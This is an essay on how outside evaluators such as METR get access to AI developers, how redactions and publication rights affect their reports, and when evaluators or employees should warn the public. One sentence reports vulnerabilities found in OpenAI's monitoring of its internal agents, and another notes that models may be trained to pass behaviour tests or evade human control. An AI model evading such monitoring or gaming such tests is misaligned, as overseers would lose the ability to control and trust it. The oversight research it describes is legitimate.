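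Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and risk showing other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the dangers that worried METR.

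This is a reasonable defence of hiding the causes. If a particular training method accounts for much of the speed-up, a careful description of it would help every rival. But it doesn't justify writing "not yet by a factor of 2" instead of "roughly two", since rivals couldn't learn how to achieve the speed-up from either phrase. Luckily the agreement let METR publish its comment on that wording, so the gap became public even though most of the evidence didn't.

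The redactions did more damage to METR's larger conclusion, that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR says that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. METR's team also disagreed among themselves. An outsider who suspects that METR weighed the evidence badly cannot check. thezvi welcomed the investigation and would have preferred fewer redactions, but thought them worth accepting if the report could not have been published otherwise. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full report without Anthropic having to show it to its competitors.

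### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, while METR was still working on the acceleration report, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with much narrower redaction rights. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on similar risks.

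Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level when Anthropic announced the scheme. It can publish assessments of risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may also publicly describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

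METR's right to object in public gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because the company now has to consider how a removal will look when METR describes it. Under the pilot's terms, METR had to meet a relatively high bar to object even in private.

If the categories are as narrow as Anthropic describes, they probably would not have covered much of what it removed from the November report, such as staff surveys or spending on agents. McCandlish says the November work began earlier and was separate from the embedded scheme, so the two sets of terms overlapped for a few weeks. A future report by the embedded team on the same subject would therefore be a good test of whether the new terms make a difference.

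The contracted evaluator in the hypothetical case knows about the forty test sessions. If it needs approval to publish, the developer can block the report. If the developer can redact any non-public information, it can remove the number of sessions. An evaluator with METR's November rights could still say that the redacted material undermined the developer's statement about its framework. Under Anthropic's terms for METR, the evaluator could publish the number, because it is not customer data, legal advice or an architectural detail.

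The evaluator's staff would still have to be careful about what they said elsewhere. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff may not comment on a developer based on non-public knowledge. Its policy lists two mistakes to avoid: denying that METR has access to something, since even a denial can reveal information, and betting on public prediction markets about matters on which staff may have inside knowledge. On the mandate view this strictness is justified, because the agreement allows METR to publish a considered assessment, not to drop hints at a conference.

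### OpenAI's agreements and the White House accord

Before Anthropic announced its tiers, researchers and evaluators had worried that the leading companies could influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's mid-November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire address these worries less fully than Anthropic's highest tier does. Transluce and Goodfire develop methods for examining how AI models behave and work internally.

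Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential in some sense, so what they can publish depends largely on how broadly OpenAI defines the word. Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff, who are often the only people able to explain why the company made a decision.

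| Engagement | Could the developer stop publication? | What could it remove? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some METR evaluations before the 2026 pilot | Yes, by withholding approval | In effect, anything |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR's report on Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | No, as far as the main conclusions went | Any non-public information |
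| Anthropic's lowest level | Yes | In effect, anything |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | Narrow categories, such as customers' data and model architecture |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

According to UA.News, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed an agreement with the White House to conduct independent evaluations. With six companies signed on, it is harder for a company to go without any outside evaluation. But a company can still control what the public reads about an outside evaluation, as at Anthropic's lowest level. An agreement would need to cover publication, redaction and withdrawal to give an evaluator a mandate like METR's.

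### Doubts about an invited evaluator

The most serious objection is that the developer chooses the evaluator and can decline to invite it back. A commenter on METR's account of the pilot wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's admission about the unflattering claims suggests that this pressure has some effect.

METR has tried to remove financial pressure. It says it relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept gifts made by their employees or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, which it needs for research as well as evaluations. A developer could therefore still punish METR by withholding access, and no donor can replace access to an unreleased model.

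METR has nevertheless criticised companies that it depends on. It rejected the reasoning in a section of an Anthropic report in May, called another inadequate in October and disputed the company's wording in November. Anthropic expanded METR's access during the same period. In late October METR also publicly described vulnerabilities that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found in three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. So METR is willing to publish bad news, but it is harder to know whether it would do so if the news threatened a company's survival, or whether companies with worse news would have invited METR in.

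Publicizing an agreement gives the evaluator some protection. Anthropic has said publicly that METR is inside the company, so people would notice if it dropped METR after a harsh report. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, and investors might ask why it had dropped METR. A developer that doesn't announce its work with evaluators doesn't face this pressure.

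Some critics think METR is socially too close to Anthropic. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article from a partisan outlet, repeats a New York Post report that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague and housemate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. METR does describe itself as a spin-off of that organisation, the Alignment Research Center. The article also complains about links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has many supporters in AI safety.

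The field is small, and METR's staff page now lists Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research. But it isn't clear which way such ties would bias an evaluator. Friendship might make METR gentle with Anthropic, while a shared fear of losing control of AI might make it too quick to believe alarming evidence. thezvi points out that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the November finding doesn't look like the product of an alarmist bias. METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and commits to disclosing conflicts it can't remove. That helps with a former employer or a shareholding, but less with a shared way of thinking, which people may not recognise as a conflict.

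A more practical complaint is that the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and could spend most of their time keeping up with them. Krell's company sells security services, so it may have an interest in more auditing, but the point about team size is hard to deny.

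A small embedded team can expose safety gaps, but a developer shouldn't present the team's failure to report any as proof that none exist. Suppose six people have time to read a tenth of the relevant records, chosen at random, and three records would each reveal a gap. They would find at least one of the three about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The team's size is no reason to doubt a gap it reports, but readers learn very little if it reports none.

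Each outside evaluator given access also adds another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### When the agreed terms fail

The mandate view is harder to defend when an evaluator finds something its agreement doesn't let it publish. A strict supporter would say the evaluator must keep quiet, because its right to speak came from the agreement. But the evaluator's promise has the same limits as the employee's. A developer may ask it to protect a training method, but an honest evaluator would never have agreed to redactions that keep a false statement about safety from being corrected.

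The evaluator should first object and ask the developer to correct the statement. It could then refuse to publish a misleading version of its report, end the engagement and say publicly that it has done so, without giving details. It could also tell an authority. A silent exit clause may bar the evaluator from mentioning the engagement at all, which is a strong reason not to accept one.

Financial auditing has a better rule. An American public company must announce a change of auditor within four business days and say whether the two had disagreed over matters such as accounting principles. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but they can't quietly drop one after a disagreement. AI developers could adopt the same practice now by promising to announce when any evaluator with access leaves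 and to let the evaluator add its own statement.

### A mandate from the public

A law could go further and take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Bank examiners are the obvious model, and Anthropic itself has used the comparison, but it is misleading in two ways. An examiner works for a regulator with legal power to demand records. METR has no such power, so Anthropic could refuse to give it material that Anthropic thought too sensitive. But METR has the right to tell the public what it thinks, while American bank examiners' findings are mostly secret and a bank may not even publish its own rating.

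A publicly mandated evaluator could have both powers. The law would require each large developer to admit an evaluator it hadn't picked. The evaluator could demand records and publish its conclusions, and a public authority would get the unredacted report. The authority could then check whether the developer had redacted a real secret or just an embarrassing number. This would have been useful in November, when the public had to trust METR about evidence that Anthropic had hidden. A mandate would also cover companies that never invite evaluators, which a voluntary scheme can't do.

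Voluntary access has a real advantage because people who want an assessment to succeed will help with it. METR says that Anthropic gave it more help than expected, including a lot of time from the two researchers who probably knew most about measuring the speed-up. A developer acting under compulsion might send the required files and leave the evaluator to work out what they mean. The law could also give the government too much power over publication, and officials may have their own reasons to keep bad news about a favoured company quiet.

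Legislators could reduce both problems by setting minimum terms and letting developers offer more. They could guarantee evaluators the right to publish their conclusions, limit redactions to a short list and require public notice of any withdrawal, while leaving the details of access to negotiation. Anthropic has already accepted terms close to the first two, so other developers would find it hard to argue that those terms are unworkable.

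## The case for waiting for expert agreement

An evaluator who has the right to publish may still be wrong. Some people therefore think nobody should publicly accuse a developer of a safety gap unless other experts have confirmed it or it breaches a standard the field already accepts.

The argument for waiting is that AI evaluators don't yet share a method. When a food inspector fails a restaurant, she applies a written rule, and another inspector would probably reach the same result. Two competent AI evaluators can test the same model with different prompts, allow a different number of attempts, set different thresholds for failure and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Until they agree on a method, each verdict is one evaluator's opinion, and publishing it is unfair to the developer, which can't defend itself against a standard that nobody wrote down beforehand.

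False alarms also do harm. If an accusation collapses, the developer can cite it against the next one, and reporters and officials will be slower to listen. Someone who goes public on thin evidence therefore risks her own credibility and that of later accusers, who may be right.

### What would count as agreement

Before anyone runs a test, experts can agree on a common standard for what to test, how many times, and what result counts as a failure. The developer in the constructed case chose 100 sessions itself, and no shared standard settles whether even that many would be enough. The employee can therefore show that her company broke its promise, but she can't cite an accepted rule that forty sessions are too few.

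Agreement can also come from replication, when a second team reaches the same answer to the same question. In July 2025 two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, separately rated the leading developers. According to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025), both found worrying gaps in even the best company's plans and ranked Anthropic first, with a C+ from one and 35 out of 100 from the other. Both relied heavily on what the companies had disclosed, though, so their agreement is better evidence that they read the documents correctly than that the documents were accurate.

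In a joint assessment, many specialists write down what they agree on. The best known is the International AI Safety Report. About a hundred experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some thirty governments. The report covers what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It doesn't assess whether a particular company kept a particular promise, so an employee who waited for it to confirm the forty sessions would never get that confirmation.

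Some panels do judge individual companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but the objection is serious. A panel can agree on every grade while using criteria that some companies have reasons to reject.

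### How much a second report is worth

Replication is valuable because it filters out mistakes, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before anyone investigates, there is a 30% chance that a developer has a certain safety gap. An evaluator who investigates will report a gap 80% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If she reports one, the chance that it is real rises to about 77% (0.24 divided by 0.24 + 0.07). If a second evaluator reports the same gap from separate evidence, the chance rises to about 96% (0.192 divided by 0.192 + 0.007).

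The second report adds much less if both evaluators relied on the same hidden evidence, such as records the company chose to show them. Suppose the second evaluator therefore ends up with the first one's verdict nine times out of ten and judges independently only the tenth time.

| What the public has heard | Chance that the gap is real |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% |
| One evaluator reports a gap | 77% |
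| A second reports it, from mostly the same hidden evidence | 79% |
| A second reports it, from separate evidence | 96% |
| A second looks at separate evidence and reports no gap | 43% |

Out of 100 investigations with these numbers, publishing after one report would expose 24 real gaps and raise 7 false alarms. Requiring two independent reports would expose about 19 real gaps and raise fewer than one false alarm. Waiting for the second report therefore avoids about 6.3 false alarms but leaves about 4.8 more real gaps hidden, so it is better only if a false alarm does at least three-quarters as much harm as a hidden gap. When the suspected gap is a misleading sentence about biological weapons, a false alarm probably does less harm than that.

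The less likely a gap is before anyone reports it, the stronger the case for waiting. If the initial chance were 5%, one report would raise it only to about 30%, so most such accusations would be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that a second evaluator can get access to the evidence. When a gap appears only in internal records, the developer decides who sees those records. A rule that nobody may speak without confirmation would let the developer suppress an accurate report by refusing access to anyone who might confirm it.

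### Cotra's reply

Ajeya Cotra published the main reply, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), in a personal capacity in September 2026. She accepts much of the premise, calling the science of loss-of-control risk, the danger that people lose control of AI systems, "to put it generously, nascent". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

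She concludes instead that the field most needs much more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies do to manage it. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and most of what developers claim is too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or refute, so confirmation may never come. She argues that companies should publish more evidence, and that outside investigators should produce some too and share as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions.

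She names three benefits:

1. Companies learn from each other. It is socially and legally awkward for competitors to share details privately, so their researchers read each other's public reports to see how others train or monitor models. Those reports are rarely detailed enough for another company to copy a method and find out whether it works.
2. Outside scientists can take part. At present they know too little to contribute much to a discussion of standards. They would be harmed by a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from going faster, so Cotra expects that standards they helped to write would strike a different balance between safety and speed.
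3. Readers can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job. If it has to explain its evidence and methods, a company gets less out of hiring a friendly one.

Cotra still wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. But while the advocates of waiting want agreement before publication, she thinks experts can't reach agreement until they have something to examine.

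This seems right, but publishing evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about Anthropic's data in November, and outsiders with the same data would probably disagree too. But they could at least see which assumptions divided them, which a verdict alone or a heavily redacted report wouldn't show. Cotra also works for METR, so she is arguing for more of what her employer does. She concedes that full openness isn't achievable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code.

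Her argument allows an evaluator to publish before experts agree if it shows them what it found. It gives less support for publishing an accusation without the evidence behind it. Evaluators will still have to ask readers to trust that they aren't lying, but they will need to ask readers to trust their judgement much less often.

### False claims and unsupported ones

METR's May 2026 review is a good example of criticism that doesn't need to wait for agreement. It covered one part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

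METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model, which METR said had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would be 5% of the result in a survey of twenty people, for example. And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the work.

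From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR kept the mistake on record by publishing separate reviews of the original text and the expected changes, and by telling readers to start with the review of the original.

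An unsupported claim may be true, but the reasons given for it don't show that it is. A critic can call a claim unsupported after examining only the argument, but she has to know the facts to call it false. METR agreed with Anthropic about the danger, so it could not have accused Anthropic of misstating it. It could fairly say that the public had been given poor reasons to believe something reassuring, which is an overstated claim and therefore a safety gap.

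How much expert agreement an accusation needs depends on the kind of accusation. "The company ran forty sessions and said it had followed its framework" can be checked by counting the sessions and reading the company's statement. "Forty clean sessions don't rule out a rare fault" takes some statistics, which any trained reader can check. Only "this model is dangerous" needs test methods that specialists accept, and the argument for waiting applies mainly to accusations of this kind.

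People often confuse an evaluator's view of a safety argument with its view of the conclusion. A journalist may turn "METR found the evidence inadequate" into "METR says the model is unsafe", and a developer may turn it into "METR agrees that the risk is very low". An evaluator can make both distortions harder by stating its view of the conclusion and its view of the argument in the same sentence, as METR did.

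### What a thousand signatures establish

If experts can't agree on methods, they might still sign a joint verdict. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" after three sentences accusing the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, using a reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, and quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules.

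At least 80 people had signed the petition at its launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Six days later it had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that led the effort. On launch day, the centre had been less direct about its role, saying in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing.

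The early signatories include people who work on AI risk or machine learning, such as Thomas Dietterich, Stephen Casper and Judea Pearl, as well as Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project. They also include several pure mathematicians, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal. None of the roughly ninety people named on the site lists Anthropic as a present or former employer, so the signatures don't appear to reflect inside knowledge. In the calculation above, they count as many reports based on much the same public evidence. Agreement among many readers makes a simple misreading less likely, but a thousand signatures are barely stronger evidence than a hundred.

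The signatories also don't agree on why they signed. Dellinger (2026), a Gizmodo reporter, argues in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to accept. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, worries that Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on everyone else. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the race itself threatens everyone's life. In a statement quoted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but share a fear of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. They therefore agree much more about Anthropic's power than about the quality of its precautions.

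Some of the charges are easy to check, such as whether Anthropic weakened its pledges. It had promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if rivals carried on. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), it dropped that promise in February and now says it will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going on would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It is fair to call this weakening, but harder to defend the claim that Anthropic did it quietly, since the company published the new policy and a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, discussed it with Time, rejecting the idea that it was a reversal.

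The evidence for the lobbying charge is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted several bills, including SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. Exame points out that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047, later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and supported SB 53 the next year. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, is better evidence for the signatories. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by saying that Congress should override state law only with a very strong national standard, and he promised to revise the wording. But the draft was not such a standard, as thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

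Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin a few weeks earlier, in a post that thezvi reprinted. Amodei wrote that large companies should expect harsh criticism almost daily and admitted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as adopting strict biological safeguards that annoy legitimate scientists and withholding a powerful model from general release between February and June. He argued that racing is part of the strategy because a careful company can raise standards across the industry only if it is at the frontier. On the first day of trading, he promised to develop AI slowly enough to be confident of keeping it under control, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the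 AI startup*.

The two sides mostly agree that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while also building towards it. They disagree about whether that can be justified, and a list of signatories can't settle the question. Soares made a better contribution the day after the statement appeared, because readers can judge his argument regardless of who else endorses it. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

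Signatures show who is willing to hold a view publicly. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement's purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. That knowledge makes it easier for others to speak up, including an employee who thinks she is alone in her doubts.

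Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from who didn't sign. Nathan Lambert, who runs an AI lab and favours publishing model weights, agreed with part of the statement but found it too strong to sign. Hendrycks wrote that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with it but didn't sign, for fear of losing relationships or future funding. He was promoting the statement and named none of the groups, so it is hard to know how many there were. But the centre also makes the more general claim that Anthropic's leaders now provide most of the money for AI safety organisations. If that is even roughly true, experts' silence about Anthropic is weak evidence that they see nothing wrong. METR doesn't take money from Anthropic's leaders, so it is in a better position to disagree.

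### When a lone dissenter should go first

Advocates of waiting can point out that people remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about the race to build self-improving AI, may look like one who was right. WPXI said that METR's November finding about the pace of Anthropic's progress "underscored" his concerns. The finding supported him on the pace, but it didn't show that the company was gambling with people's lives, and METR's report can't produce agreement on that judgement.

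The case for speaking before experts agree is strongest when the dissenter has evidence that other experts can't get. They can't confirm a session count they have never seen, for example, and the public can't infer anything from their silence about it. She should not wait for a panel to say what she saw, how she knows, and what she doesn't know, so that someone with access can check.

An evaluator's case for going public before experts agree is weaker when she has the same evidence as everyone else and interprets it more pessimistically. She is free to argue her view in public, and science would be worse if people didn't, but she should present it as an interpretation that colleagues dispute, not as the exposure of something a company hid. If independent colleagues have looked and found nothing, that should lower her confidence, as the 43% in the table suggests. But if they would have kept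 quiet whatever they found because the developer pays for their work, their silence should hardly lower it.

The tester in the constructed case may have both sorts of evidence. She knows the number of sessions, and one of the forty may have produced an answer that alarmed her. She can report the number on her own authority. Before she tells anyone outside the field that the model is dangerous, she should ask another specialist in biological misuse to read that answer. This could take only hours if she can find one who is allowed to see it.

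## The case for warning the public directly

The tester in the constructed case could spend months on reports, notice periods and second opinions before telling any outsider that the company ran only forty sessions. Some people think she may skip all of that, because the people who would suffer if the model turned out to be dangerous have a claim to know what the company knows about the danger, and anyone with that knowledge may pass it on. On this view, she doesn't have to show that the company broke a law or that she tried another channel first.

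Outside AI, people often take it for granted that someone who sees a danger may warn the public directly. If a worker at a chemical plant sees a tank leaking towards a row of houses, she can knock on the doors. Nobody would blame her for not filling in the plant's incident form first, or ask whether the leak breached a regulation. She would still have to be honest about what she saw. It is less clear how well this comparison holds for a misleading sentence in a model report.

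### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the AI industry, the argument for warning the public directly grew out of a dispute over paperwork. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human can.

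Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing staff to sign nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms to keep their vested shares, which often made up most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and described the terms to the journalist Kelsey Piper, then at Vox.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that OpenAI's exit agreements would have barred former employees from criticising the company indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. This goes well beyond confidentiality, which a company can justify when it needs to keep a training method from its rivals. A former employee who called OpenAI's published safety framework weak would have revealed no secret, but could still have lost their shares. OpenAI also asked people to sign as they were leaving, after they had earned the shares, so it is hard to argue that they freely accepted this rule when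 they joined. Anyone who had signed took a risk by complaining publicly about the agreement, which may help to explain why the practice lasted so long.

OpenAI quickly apologised and said it wouldn't enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that this left it and every other developer legally free to propose similar ones. After the episode, in May 2024, outsiders also had less reason to take former employees' silence as a sign that few of them had anything bad to report.

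### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. The prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

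The signatories asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
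4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The argument about confidentiality starts from the fact that developers know much that outsiders don't, including how well their precautions work. In 2024 they had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold them to account. But their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company, which might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

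The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they said, employees should stay free to tell the public. This is close to the last-resort view, except that the company has to build a good channel before it can expect anyone to use it.

OpenAI's 2026 policy does not meet the letter's demanding test. It lets staff report anonymously inside the company and go to government bodies, but not to an independent expert organisation, so by the letter's standard its employees may still go to the public. The letter's premise that companies have only weak duties to share information is weaker now, because California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. An employee is therefore less likely to be the public's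 only source of information, but she may still be the only person who can say that the published information is wrong.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

### Davis on complicity

The signatories asked for freedom to speak. Michael Davis argues that insiders sometimes have a duty to. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis set out three problems for theories like De George's, which justify whistleblowing by the harm it prevents:

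- **Burden.** People normally have a duty to rescue strangers only when it costs them little, and whistleblowing often costs a great deal.
- **Missing harm.** Many admired whistleblowers exposed deceit or fraud that didn't injure anyone in the way that a dangerous car does.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so few could have had the good reason to expect success that De George's duty requires.

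Davis instead bases the duty to speak on the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. She must reveal what she knows if she learned it through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation, and believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. This deals with all three problems, because most people accept that keeping out of wrongdoing can require sacrifice, the wrong doesn't have to injure anyone, and she has stopped contributing once she speaks, even if nobody listens.

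One of Davis's examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against launching the shuttle in January 1986, but his managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. He then gave a presidential commission evidence that contradicted the company's account. His evidence came too late to save the crew, but if he had kept quiet, his work would have helped the company mislead the commission.

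This theory fits the tester's case well. The company relied on her sessions to claim that it had tested the model in line with its framework. If she resigns without giving a reason, her results will still support that claim. So if misleading the public about a biological-weapons test counts as a serious wrong, she has a duty to speak even if the model is harmless.

Davis's theory covers fewer people than the public might want. A colleague on another team who saw the count did nothing to support the false statement, so he has no duty under the theory, though his information is just as good. Davis also lets the whistleblower tell a suitable representative of the public, which could be a regulator. He doesn't require her to complain internally first, but if her manager would correct the report tomorrow, she would hardly be contributing to a wrong by asking him today to fix it.

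### What people who bear a risk can claim

The democratic argument is a better reason to tell the public directly. Kumar and Santoro hold that people have a presumptive interest in learning that someone is treating them unjustly, or violating their civil or political rights, without their knowledge.

This applies to AI only if secretly imposing a risk counts as an injustice. A developer that releases a risky model exposes people who never agreed to the risk and can't avoid it by not using the product. They can still vote, protest and press legislators for rules, but they will do this badly if the developer has misinformed them about the danger. Misinforming them therefore wrongs them by weakening their say, whether or not the model ever hurts anyone.

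The case for warning the public directly supports revealing the number of sessions, because people can use it to check whether a promised precaution happened. It gives little reason to reveal how the model works, because voters rarely need to know the architecture to decide whether they want stricter rules.

Joe Benton (2026) makes a similar argument in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He thinks that merely holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

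Officials act for the public in a democracy, so telling them should be enough if they have the power to act and the public can see whether they used it. But California exempts employees' reports under its AI law from public-records requests, so voters might never learn that the state had received a warning and ignored it.

Ceva and Bocchiola see whistleblowing as an ordinary duty, but their theory supports direct public warnings less than this might suggest. They base the duty on the idea that people who hold roles in an institution must account to one another for how they use the powers of those roles. On this view, a tester who questions the forty sessions at a meeting is doing her job. But she owes this duty first to her colleagues, and the theory fits a ministry, whose staff hold public office, better than a private company.

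### Warnings that named no gap

Several researchers left AI companies in 2026 and told the public why. Most warned of a danger without accusing their employer of misdescribing it.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Outsiders can't check these claims. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage. People who resign publicly are probably among the most worried, so their statements are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks.

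Jacob Coxon drew far more attention when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had little to gain by making the company's products sound powerful.

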